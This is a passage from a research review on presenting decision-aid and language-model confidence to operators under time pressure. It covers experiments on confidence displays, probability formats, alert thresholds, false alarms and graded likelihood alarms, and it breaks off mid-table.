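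Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such lists in a randomised trial with members of the public. Participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and others saw conformal lists, which averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers depending on the task. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal lists than with the fixed lists, but they were not always faster than people with no help. The participants had no deadline, and no group saw a single answer with a percentage, so it is unclear whether that format or a conformal list would work better for someone with ten seconds to decide.

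### Pilots with a running confidence display

The main cockpit experiment on system confidence used a neural-network icing aid. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had two groups of 15 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. They told one group only how reliable the aid was overall. The other group saw the aid's continually updated confidence and how it had changed over time.

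The pilots with the running display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better.

The reversals matter because the wrong recovery can deepen the stall. A pilot who knows only that the aid is usually right has little reason to doubt this diagnosis, and may pull harder when the first pull doesn't help. Low or falling confidence gives the pilot a reason to try the opposite recovery. McGuirl and Sarter argue that it is difficult to decide case by case whether to follow an aid when you know only its overall reliability.

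The experiment supports showing confidence that changes with the situation. It can't show how much of the benefit came from seeing the current value and how much from seeing its history, because the same group saw both. The benefit also depends on the confidence being informative. If the displayed confidence had stayed at 95% while the recovery was failing, it would have encouraged pilots to persist with the wrong response.

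### When conditions are new to the system

Confidence can stay high while accuracy falls, and this is most likely in conditions that weren't in the training data. The icing network always divides 100% confidence among ice on the wing, ice on the tail and no ice, even if the real problem is debris damage to the wing. If the readings resemble those for tail icing, the network may report tail icing with high confidence. Ordinary calibration tests won't reveal this problem, because engineers usually take the test cases from the same kinds of flight as the training data.

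An aid can be calibrated on average but overconfident in some conditions. Suppose the aid in the earlier example, which is right 92% of the time overall but only 60% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, always shows 92% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated on average, but a display programmed to stop giving commands below 90% confidence would keep giving them in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers therefore need to check calibration separately for each kind of condition.

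In other cases confidence falls as the task gets harder, but by less than accuracy does. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 language models to predict a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probabilities from US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when the true figure was 9.6%. As the task got easier, they tended to become underconfident.

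Some versions of conformal prediction adjust their threshold after recent mistakes, but they need a stream of known outcomes, which a crew facing a new kind of failure doesn't have. A more direct safeguard is to check separately whether the current readings resemble the training data. If they don't, the display can replace the percentage with a notice that the aid is outside its tested range.

### What people do with the wrong percentage

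People often fail to notice that an aid's confidence is too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to name the city in a photograph. They answered first, then saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was always right 70% of the time, but its average confidence differed between groups:

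| Average confidence shown | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

The advice was equally accurate in all three groups, but it helped most when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the mismatch.

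In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their practice answers. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but they also trusted its answers less and rejected more good advice, so their results were no better overall. A warning that the percentages are too high is therefore a poor substitute for correcting them.

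Practice with feedback may work better. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge from an AI's confidence whether its answer was right, with feedback after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. People did about as well with an underconfident AI. When the experimenters reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a likely error, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

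Few pilots will ever face 50 real emergencies with immediate feedback, although a simulator could provide some of that practice. What they learn may also go out of date. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people need to keep adjusting their trust as a system's performance changes.

#### Confidence that rubs off

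An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated. The participants were right only 64% of the time alone.

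During the middle stage, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence, and remained closer to it after the AI was removed. Their accuracy didn't change. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% confidence made their calibration worse. Immediate feedback weakened the effect. When the AI acted as an adviser, people with poorer calibration were also more likely to reject its correct advice, probably because they were too sure of their own answers.

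*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a related but small effect. When the AI's certainty was high, people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions on a seven-point scale. An operator's confidence is therefore not an independent check on the aid's confidence.

In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (November 2026), 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then worked alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and the third saw only the AI's answers. Only the first group became better calibrated, and its calibration error fell by about a third. People seem to have learned from the cautious figures to avoid extreme judgements.

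The best confidence figures for training may therefore differ from the best ones for live use. A trainer might choose cautious figures to curb overconfidence, but in a cockpit the same figures could lead pilots to reject good advice, as participants did in the city-photograph experiment. Whether to show the exact probability is also unsettled. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that people made better decisions when researchers adjusted a calibrated model's output using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities.

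### Confidence from language models

Engineers can get a language model's confidence in two main ways. They can read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or ask it to write down how sure it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used the first method for multiple-choice questions. They read the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1.

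A model's written confidence is easier to get than its word probabilities, because it needs no access to the model's internals, but it is often much less reliable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that, for the same answers to a hard ten-choice test, models' written confidence averaged 25 to 60 points above the confidence from their word probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside the models, but it was almost unrelated to the confidence they expressed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

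The reliability of stated confidence varies widely between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions, using the Brier score, where lower is better and random guessing with 25% confidence gives 0.1875. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, although it was one of the newer models. In a separate test, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that Apple's on-device model expressed about 99% confidence almost regardless of the answer, with an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance.

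Strong performance doesn't guarantee good calibration. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several leading models a chart-reading test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged about 98% confidence, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. If a designer replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the display would show about the same confidence, but there would be about five times as many errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found the same problem on a different task, where confidence was more useful for identifying which model had answered than for judging whether the answer was right.

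In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematics problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that counted, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Letting the model choose probably widened this gap, because it was more likely to pick problems it had overrated. Its estimates still tended to be higher for the problems it solved (AUROC 0.71). It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. An aid could use such estimates to choose which option to check first, but a display shouldn't show them as percentages until engineers have recalibrated them on the operator's task.

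Expressing confidence in words instead of numbers can still mislead operators. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models put probability words in much the same order as people do, but attach distorted values to them. In experiments with 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues found that users overestimated how often the models were right, and that longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence improved people's judgements. For a crew with seconds to act, a long explanation takes time to read and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

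## Numbers, words, bars and icons for showing probability

Even a well-calibrated probability is useless to an operator who can't take it in quickly enough. A screen can show the same probability in many forms. If an icing aid estimates a 63% probability of ice on the tail, the display could show "63%", the word "high", a bar filled to just under two-thirds, a "1" beside the first of three diagnoses, or a slightly faded picture of the tailplane. On a map, the designer can blur or shade the areas with poor data.

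| Format | What the operator does with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Reads each number, remembers it, compares it with the others and judges whether the difference matters | Very little |
| Category word | Reads the word and recalls what it stands for | Differences within a category |
| Bar | Compares lengths by eye | Exact values |
| Rank | Reads the order | How far apart the options are, and whether the first is any good |
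| Altered icon | Judges how faded or changed the icon is, usually from memory of the full scale | Exact values |
| Blurred or shaded map area | Checks whether a place lies in the marked area, recalls what the marking means and weighs it against distance and other facts | Often the size of the doubt |

Three percentages take more work to read than one, because the operator has to compare 63% with 25% and 12% and then decide whether 63% is enough to act on. With a category word, the designer has made that second judgement in advance, for example by counting anything above 50% as "high". An altered icon shows the uncertainty on the object itself, so the operator doesn't have to look away to a column of figures.

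### Five formats compared

Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, measured how long people took with four of these formats and with no probability shown. They recruited 45 male US Air Force pilots, who had flown 2,092 hours on average, and 45 students who had never flown. Each person used only one format.

Every participant did two tasks. The first had ten still pictures of a fighter's tactical display, each with three options, such as attacking one target, three targets or all of them. A simulated expert system, based on the judgement of ten experienced fighter pilots, gave each option a probability. The second task had six written driving problems, such as choosing between a freeway, a highway and a main road when short of fuel and time.

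| Format | Mean decision time |
|---|---|
| Category (high, medium, low) | 10.0 s |
| Rank (1, 2, 3) | 12.3 s |
| No probability | 12.9 s |
| Bar | 14.0 s |
| Percentage | 14.7 s |

Categories were significantly faster than every other condition, and percentages were significantly slower than ranks. Overall, neither percentages nor bars differed significantly from showing no probability.

These averages combine two different tasks. In the aircraft task alone, percentages and bars slowed people significantly compared with showing no probability, but categories did not significantly speed them up. Categories saved time mainly in the driving problems, and the saving was significant for the students but not for the pilots. For a cockpit, the experiment is therefore stronger evidence against percentages and bars than in favor of categories. The planner's first recommendation for Flight 1549 stayed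 valid for less time than the 4.7-second gap between the fastest and slowest formats.

None of the formats improved people's choices. In the aircraft task, students picked something other than the best option 42% of the time and pilots 23%. The students picked low-probability options just as often with the probabilities on the screen as without them. The formats also didn't significantly affect people's confidence in their decisions. Endsley and Kiris questioned whether a cockpit should show probabilities at all, and advised designers to use categories when speed is needed.

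This advice applies less widely because the scenes were static, participants had no aircraft to fly, and a slow or wrong answer had no consequences. Endsley and Kiris suspected that many students were simply guessing in the aircraft task. In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, the pilots who benefited from a continuously updated confidence display could still reverse their first response. A probability may therefore help an operator who can revise a decision, even if it does little for a single choice between three options.

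### Clear leads and near ties

An earlier British experiment suggests why percentages sometimes slow decisions. Selcon (1990), in *Decision Support in the Cockpit*, gave people driving and navigation decisions with and without a probability beside each option. When the probabilities clearly separated the options, people decided faster, felt more confident and remembered the problem's details just as well. When the probabilities were very close, people took longer than without them.

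The first list below comes from one of Endsley and Kiris's driving problems, and the second is invented. The category words are based on assumed minimums of 50% for "high" and 20% for "medium".

| Format | Clear lead | Near tie |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 63%, 25%, 12% | 36%, 33%, 31% |
| Category word | High, medium, low | Medium, medium, medium |
| Bar | One long, two short | Three of almost equal length |
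| Rank | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The best option leads by 38 points in the first list, so the reader can stop after one look. It leads by only 3 points in the second, 36% to 33%, so a reader may spend several seconds looking for a reason to prefer it, find none, and go back to studying the situation.

The second list is still useful because it shows that the aid rates the options as almost equally likely to be right. Choosing the last option instead of the first lowers the chance of being right by only 5 points, compared with 51 points in the first list. The operator would do better to choose on other grounds, such as which action is easiest to reverse. Labelling all three options with the same word makes the near-tie fairly obvious, but ranks conceal it because both lists become 1, 2, 3.

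A newer experiment also suggests that the lead matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people ten difficult visual puzzles and an AI that was right on six of them. The 20 people who saw a probability for every possible answer solved 60.5% of the puzzles. They corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw an explanation written by a language model. Neither result was significantly better than those of the other groups with AI help.

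Cohen and colleagues then used the same responses to test a simple rule, which took the AI's answer whenever the gap between its two highest probabilities was large enough and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have got 69.5% right. This figure may be optimistic, because the researchers calculated it after the experiment and nobody worked with such a system. Still, it suggests that people didn't fully use the information in the gap when they saw the whole list of probabilities. Showing probabilities didn't help in a second task with verbal logic questions, where people got 47.0% right with them and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone.

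### Icons that fade or change shape

A list suits a choice between a few options, but an air-defence operator may have dozens of objects on the screen, each with an uncertain identity. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002), Finger and Bisantz tested icons that looked more degraded, or blended the symbols for friend and enemy, as the identity became less certain. After confirming that people could rank the icons by uncertainty, they had participants identify contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly, using degraded icons, ordinary icons with probabilities, or degraded icons with probabilities. Participants with only degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest. Adding probabilities to the degraded icons brought no benefit, perhaps because it gave participants more to read.

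Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011) tested displays in a missile-defence game for *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*. Players had to decide whether to destroy each moving object before it reached a city, without knowing for certain whether it was a missile, a bird or a plane. Some displays made an icon more transparent as the object's identity became less certain, and others used transparency to show the probability that the object was a missile. Players did best when they could switch between displays, and numeric labels made little difference.

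Showing probabilities, as numbers or as transparency, also led players to fire earlier, at objects that were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. Firing early leaves more time for a second attempt, but firing at less likely targets also means hitting more birds and planes. Designers who add probabilities to such a display should therefore check whether operators start acting on weaker evidence, as well as whether they score better overall.

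*Visualising uncertainty in aircraft cockpits* (Kolbeinsson, 2013) found less support for degraded icons. People flew a flight simulator while reading the uncertainty shown by each icon and rating their confidence in each reading. Two sets of degraded icons came from earlier research, and a new set showed uncertainty by changing shape and colour instead. People read the new icons much more accurately and were slightly more confident. Their readings of the degraded icons varied more, and they made more errors with them when they had no time pressure or distraction. Because shape and colour changed together, the comparison can't show which helped.

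The results conflict less than they seem to, because Kolbeinsson measured how accurately people read the level of uncertainty, while the radar and missile experiments measured what people decided. A rough impression may be enough to decide which contact to examine first, and fading can give that impression for many objects at once. If the operator has to tell 60% from 80%, a few distinct shapes are probably safer, because a half-faded icon is hard to judge without a fully faded one beside it.

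### Doubtful areas on a map

Pilots also choose between places, and the data are worse for some places than for others. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020) describes an experiment in which 34 people without specialist training imagined themselves as rescue-helicopter pilots in the Swiss mountains. Each map marked six possible landing sites and showed the steepness of the ground in colour. A site had to be flat enough and far enough from cables and ski lifts. The best site was the qualifying one closest to the injured person.

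Half of the maps also had black dots over areas where the slope data were especially uncertain. The real slope there could differ by more than 5 degrees, enough to put it in a neighbouring category. Half of the people had 25 seconds per map, with an on-screen countdown, and the others had no time limit.

| | With dots | Without dots |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, 25-second limit | 86.3% | 89.9% |
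| Correct choices, no limit | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Mean decision time, 25-second limit | 16.9 s | 16.9 s |
| Mean decision time, no limit | 30.6 s | 26.4 s |
| Chose the flatter but more distant site | 61.7% | 30.6% |

The dots had no significant effect on accuracy, even for people without a time limit, who spent about four seconds longer on the dotted maps. Eye tracking showed that they used the extra time to study the map and the slope legend.

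The kind of site people chose did change. Each map had a nearby site on an acceptable slope and a more distant one on an ideal slope, and the scoring counted both as correct. With dots on the map, people were twice as likely to choose the distant site. The experimenters attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A simpler explanation is that people understood the map. By the experimenters' estimate, an uncertain site on an acceptable slope had a one-in-three chance of being too steep to land on, while the ideal site was suitable even if its slope was uncertain. The instructions also said that safety came first. Flying a little farther to avoid that risk seems reasonable, although it might be less so if a patient is bleeding heavily.

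The accuracy figures exclude decisions that people failed to make in time, so they overstate how well the 25-second group did. If missed deadlines counted as failures, that group's overall score would fall from 88% to about 80%, compared with 91% for the group with no limit. The limit didn't make people report more stress, so the experiment tested only mild time pressure.

In an experiment by Cheong and colleagues (2016), cited in the 2020 paper, people under time pressure decided whether to evacuate from a forest fire. They were most accurate when colour hue showed the uncertainty, and less accurate with text, borders, darker shades or transparency.

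However, *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) found a drawback to colour in three experiments with 923 members of the public. Participants played electricity-grid operators in an area at risk of wildfire. They saw a chart with the forecast wind speed as a shaded range, and had to decide whether to cut the power before the wind passed 50 mph. The display also showed how confident the forecasters were in their prediction. Depending on the group, it did this with text, a symbol under the chart or a change to the shaded range, using blur, transparency or a red, yellow and green scale.

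The formats had broadly similar effects on decisions, but people saw the coloured symbols as a much more natural sign of danger than the others. If a display uses red for low confidence, an operator in a hurry could therefore mistake uncertainty about the wind for dangerous wind. A blurred range looks wider than a sharp one, so a display that blurs uncertain areas may also seem to enlarge them. Fygenson and colleagues avoided this by leaving the range sharp and surrounding it with a grey fog.

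The first of the three experiments used only text, and people were less decisive when told that the forecasters had low confidence. They cut the power more often when the chance of dangerous wind was 25%, and less often when it was 50% or 75%. Under the payment scheme, they should have left the power on at 25% and cut it at 50%. Dangerous winds occurred at the stated probabilities whatever the forecasters' confidence, so the extra information led people to make the worse choice more often in both cases. People who see a confidence level beside a probability have to combine two kinds of uncertainty, and they may do it badly.

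### What newer experiments add on AI confidence

The largest recent comparison of formats, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), found small effects. Each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and appeared either alone or with a confidence label (high or low), a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, icons for its sources, or source icons with cautious or confident wording.

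People trusted the chatbot slightly more when it showed its confidence as a plain label rather than a percentage, but the difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Across all the confidence formats, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. The gap was only 0.15 points, even though the percentage version showed 85% for high confidence and 30% for low, and no format made it significantly larger. People had to study the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and never had to act on the answer, so the experiment shows what they thought of the formats but provides little evidence of how well an operator would use them.

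In interviews, eight other people did not even agree on what "confidence" meant. Some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and one thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its work. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Crews have no time to work out what 85% refers to, so they need to learn the meaning in training, and a label such as "diagnosis correct: 85%" is safer than "confidence: 85%".

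A smaller experiment looked more closely at what happens when the AI is wrong. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people answer customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI ranked eight prepared replies. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply and the other saw a traffic light. The AI ranked the right reply first for eight emails and second for the other two.

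| AI's scores for its first two replies | Traffic lights | Correct with scores | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

The colour boundary is a likely explanation. In the first email, the correct reply had a red light, which discouraged people from choosing it. In the second, both replies had yellow lights, so people had to compare the replies themselves, and more people chose the correct one. The scores had the opposite effect in the second email, since 0.57 looks like the better choice next to 0.43.

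Two AI errors are weak evidence for a general rule. The emails may have differed in difficulty, and neither difference between the formats would remain significant after a strict correction for the researchers' nine comparisons. The formats also differed significantly on a third email, where the AI was right, and Markus and colleagues couldn't explain that difference. The two groups reported similar workload on the NASA-TLX, and nobody had a deadline. Even so, the result illustrates a real hazard, because moving the boundary between yellow and red from somewhere above 0.24 to 0.20 would have turned the first email into another tie.

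### Setting the boundaries between categories

The main argument for categories is speed. An operator can read "high" at a glance, and categories were the fastest format in the 1993 experiment. But they discard information. In *Displaying uncertainty* (2005), Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch had people buy simulated stocks using probabilities shown as numbers, phrases, blurred and coloured icons, or combinations of these, and varied the number of steps in each scale. Format made little difference, but people did better with finer steps.

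Speed and detail therefore pull in opposite directions, and no experiment shows exactly where the balance lies for a pilot with ten seconds. A designer can reduce the loss by putting the boundaries where the best action changes, because the detail inside each category then matters much less. The payments in the power-cut experiment are simple enough to show how this works. A correct choice earned 5 cents, cutting the power always cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind passed 50 mph cost 10 cents. If the probability of dangerous wind is p, the average earnings in cents are:

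Cut the power: 5p − 2

Leave it on: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

The two are equal when 20p = 7, or p = 35%. Dividing the scale into equal thirds would put both 34% and 60% in the "medium" category, even though the power should stay on at 34% and go off at 60%. A boundary at 35% avoids this. The designer could also add a middle category from 30% to 40%, where the worse choice costs no more than 1 cent on average. An operator who sees that category knows that either action is acceptable and that further thought isn't worth the time.

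Other tasks need different boundaries. In the earlier invented comparison of command and status displays, the command became the better choice above 90% reliability. A "high" category starting at 50% would be useless for that decision, because it would group advice that operators should follow immediately with advice that is wrong almost half the time. The consequences of an error can also change during a flight. An early descent may be a minor nuisance at cruising height but dangerous near the ground. The designer can either move the boundaries, so that each word still indicates the same action, or keep them fixed, so that each word still indicates the same range of probabilities. Moving them fits the calculation, but crews would need to know that "high" now covers a different range.

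Boundaries also create false contrasts. If "high" starts at 50%, options at 51% and 49% get different words, while options at 51% and 95% get the same one. The software can catch the first case by marking the two leading options as tied when the gap between them is very small, regardless of where the boundary falls. It should also require a small margin before changing a word, for example switching to "high" at 52% and back to "medium" only at 48%. Otherwise, a probability hovering around 50% would make the display flicker between the two words.

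A bar or a scale with more steps is a better choice than three words when confidence changes while the operator is acting. With three words, confidence could fall from 95% to 55% during a failed stall recovery while the display still showed "high", and the pilot would miss the cue to reverse the recovery. The exact percentage can stay on another page for when the crew has time to plan. The missile-defence players did best when they could switch between displays, although an operator with only a few seconds may never open the second one.

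## From probability to alert: thresholds, false alarms and graded warnings

A category word on the screen changes when a probability crosses a boundary, but the operator has to look to see it. An alert interrupts the operator with a sound, a light or a vibration. The designer chooses the alert threshold, which is the estimated probability or measured value at which the system alerts, and the operator gets no alert for cases below it.

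Each case then ends in one of four ways. The system can alert to a real hazard (a hit), stay silent during one (a miss), alert when there is no hazard (a false alarm) or correctly stay silent. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also causes more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested two thresholds with student pilots, who watched for aircraft that would pass within three miles of their own. The alert was right 75% of the time. In 80 cases, it produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms at the higher threshold, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms at the lower one.

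Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, engineers need a better sensor or algorithm, and they measure the improvement with a figure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of hazards that trigger an alert, and F is the share of safe cases that do. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means alerts are equally common with and without a hazard. The alert in the pilots' experiment had a d′ of 1.33 at the higher threshold and 1.54 at the lower.

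### Why most alerts to rare hazards are false

Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases. The system detects 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 2% of safe cases, so its d′ is 3.70, far better than the pilots' alert. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Alert | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present (100 cases) | 95 | 5 |
| Hazard absent (99,900 cases) | 1,998 | 97,902 |

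Of the 2,093 alerts, only 95 are right, or about 4.5%. The general formula, with b as the base rate, is:

Share of alerts that are right = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

The false alarms outnumber the hits because there are 999 times as many safe cases as hazardous ones. Detecting every hazard would raise the share of correct alerts only to 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 32%. Using the same system where the hazard is ten times as common would also raise it to 32%, which is a good reason to switch an icing alert on only in cloud at temperatures near freezing.

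### When to obey an alert that is probably false

A 4.5% chance of being right sounds like grounds for ignoring the alert, but that depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability of the hazard, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of acting on a false alarm. Ignoring the alert costs pM on average, and acting on it costs (1 − p)A. Acting is better when:

pM > (1 − p)A, or p > A / (A + M)

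If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting on an alert is better than ignoring it when the chance that it is true exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If that chance is 4.5%, ignoring the alert does 2.27 units of harm on average and acting on it does 0.95, where one unit is the harm of a false alarm. The operator should therefore act on such alerts, even though about 21 of every 22 are false.

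This calculation assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If the action works only half the time, it saves 25 units instead of 50, and the threshold rises to 3.8%. If it works a third of the time, the threshold is 5.7%, and the operator would do better to ignore the alert.

Because 4.5% is an average over strong and weak alerts, the designer can also move the threshold. The next table shows the effect for the same system. It assumes that the system's readings in safe and hazardous cases form two bell curves of equal width, and that the operator obeys every alert. Costs are in units of one false alarm, and missing all 100 hazards would cost 5,000.

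| Hazards detected | False alarms | Alerts that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 8,490 | 1.2% | 8,540 |
| 95 of 100 | 1,998 | 4.5% | 2,248 |
| 85 of 100 | 388 | 18% | 1,138 |
| 80 of 100 | 214 | 27% | 1,214 |
| 50 of 100 | 11 | 82% | 2,511 |

Overall loss is lowest when the system detects about 85% of hazards. At that setting, the weakest case that triggers an alert has a 2% chance of being a hazard, which matches the threshold for acting. At the 95% setting, the weakest alerts have only a 0.2% chance of indicating a real hazard. The operator should still obey them because they sound the same as the strong ones, but the designer could halve the overall loss by removing them. At the 99% setting, obeying every alert leads to a greater loss than having no system.

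If the system produces a well-calibrated probability for each case, the designer can set the threshold at 2%. Agreeing on how much worse a missed event is than a false alarm is harder. The ratio of 50 is only an example, and a needless go-around in an airliner has very different consequences from a needless drug dose in an operating theatre.

### Compliance when the system alerts, reliance when it is silent

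The table also assumes that operators always follow the warning system, but people who have heard many false alarms often don't. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is the tendency to act when the system alerts. Reliance is the tendency to take no action when it is silent, which frees the operator to attend to other work.

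In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are right, and reliance on how often silence is right. In the base-rate example, alerts are right 4.5% of the time and silence is right 99.995% of the time, so an operator could reasonably doubt every alert and still stop watching the raw data between alerts.

False alarms mainly damage compliance. Operators respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found that 90% of people acted on nearly all alarms when the alarms were right 90% of the time, but only 8% did when the alarms were right half the time. Many of the others acted on alarms roughly as often as the alarms were right. In the base-rate example, an operator with this habit would act on a random 4.5% of the alerts and incur a cost of about 4,880, hardly better than the 5,000 for ignoring them all.

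An operator who has seen the system miss a hazard relies on it less and starts checking the raw data even when there is no alert, which hurts performance on the main task. Wickens and Colcombe saw signs of this when they compared their two thresholds. Their pilots watched for traffic while keeping a cursor on target, a task that stood in for flying. With the lower threshold, which produced fewer misses, the pilots' tracking error was 11% smaller. They also distinguished conflicts from safe passes much better (a d′ of 3.38, compared with 1.89), although they took about a second longer to respond when the tracking was easy.

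The comparison favours a low threshold, but a different group of 12 pilots flew with each setting, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the jump in accuracy. Alerts in their study were still right about 70% of the time at the lower threshold, so the result is weak evidence about a system whose alerts are right 4.5% of the time.

Colcombe, in a dissertation with four experiments on the same kind of traffic display, reported the opposite effect on the main task. Aids with more false alarms led to more tracking error and poorer working memory. A lower threshold probably has two opposing effects, either of which can be larger: fewer misses let operators look away from the raw data, but more alerts interrupt them.

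False alarms can also make operators trust the system less when it gives no alarm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. An operator who has just checked a false alarm may reasonably wonder what else the system gets wrong. A designer who counts only the seconds lost to each false alarm will therefore underestimate the harm it does.

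### Alarms that grade their own certainty

An operator who hears the same sound for every alert can't tell a 0.2% chance of a hazard from a 50% chance. A likelihood alarm uses different signals for weak and strong evidence, so the operator can respond to each differently.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed likelihood alarms and tested them on only four people. The participants did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or "no-signal" condition, and a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The likelihood alarm improved the judgements when tracking was difficult but did not improve the tracking itself. The researchers concluded that such alarms could help people divide their attention and did not necessarily add to the load on it.

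In a larger test in Berlin, reported in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) had 60 people run a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked a container every eight seconds, and they decided whether to repair each one. Thirty in every 100 containers were faulty. An ordinary alarm gave 68 red alerts per 100 containers, and 43% of them were correct. The graded alarm flagged the same 68 containers but divided them into 16 red alerts, of which 88% were correct, and 52 amber alerts, of which 29% were correct.

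People with the ordinary alarm acted on about 70% of its alerts. People with the graded alarm acted on 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the amber ones, made fewer wrong decisions and completed more orders. In another version of the task, people could check a picture of the container before deciding. People with the ordinary alarm checked 92% of its alerts. People with the graded alarm checked 92% of the amber alerts but only 37% of the red ones, and acted on the other red ones without checking. Both groups made equally few wrong decisions in this version, but the group with the graded alarm still completed more orders.

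Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, then tested whether another level would help. They gave each of 44 people one of three alarms and no way to check the containers.

| Alarm | Signal | Chance that the container was faulty | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
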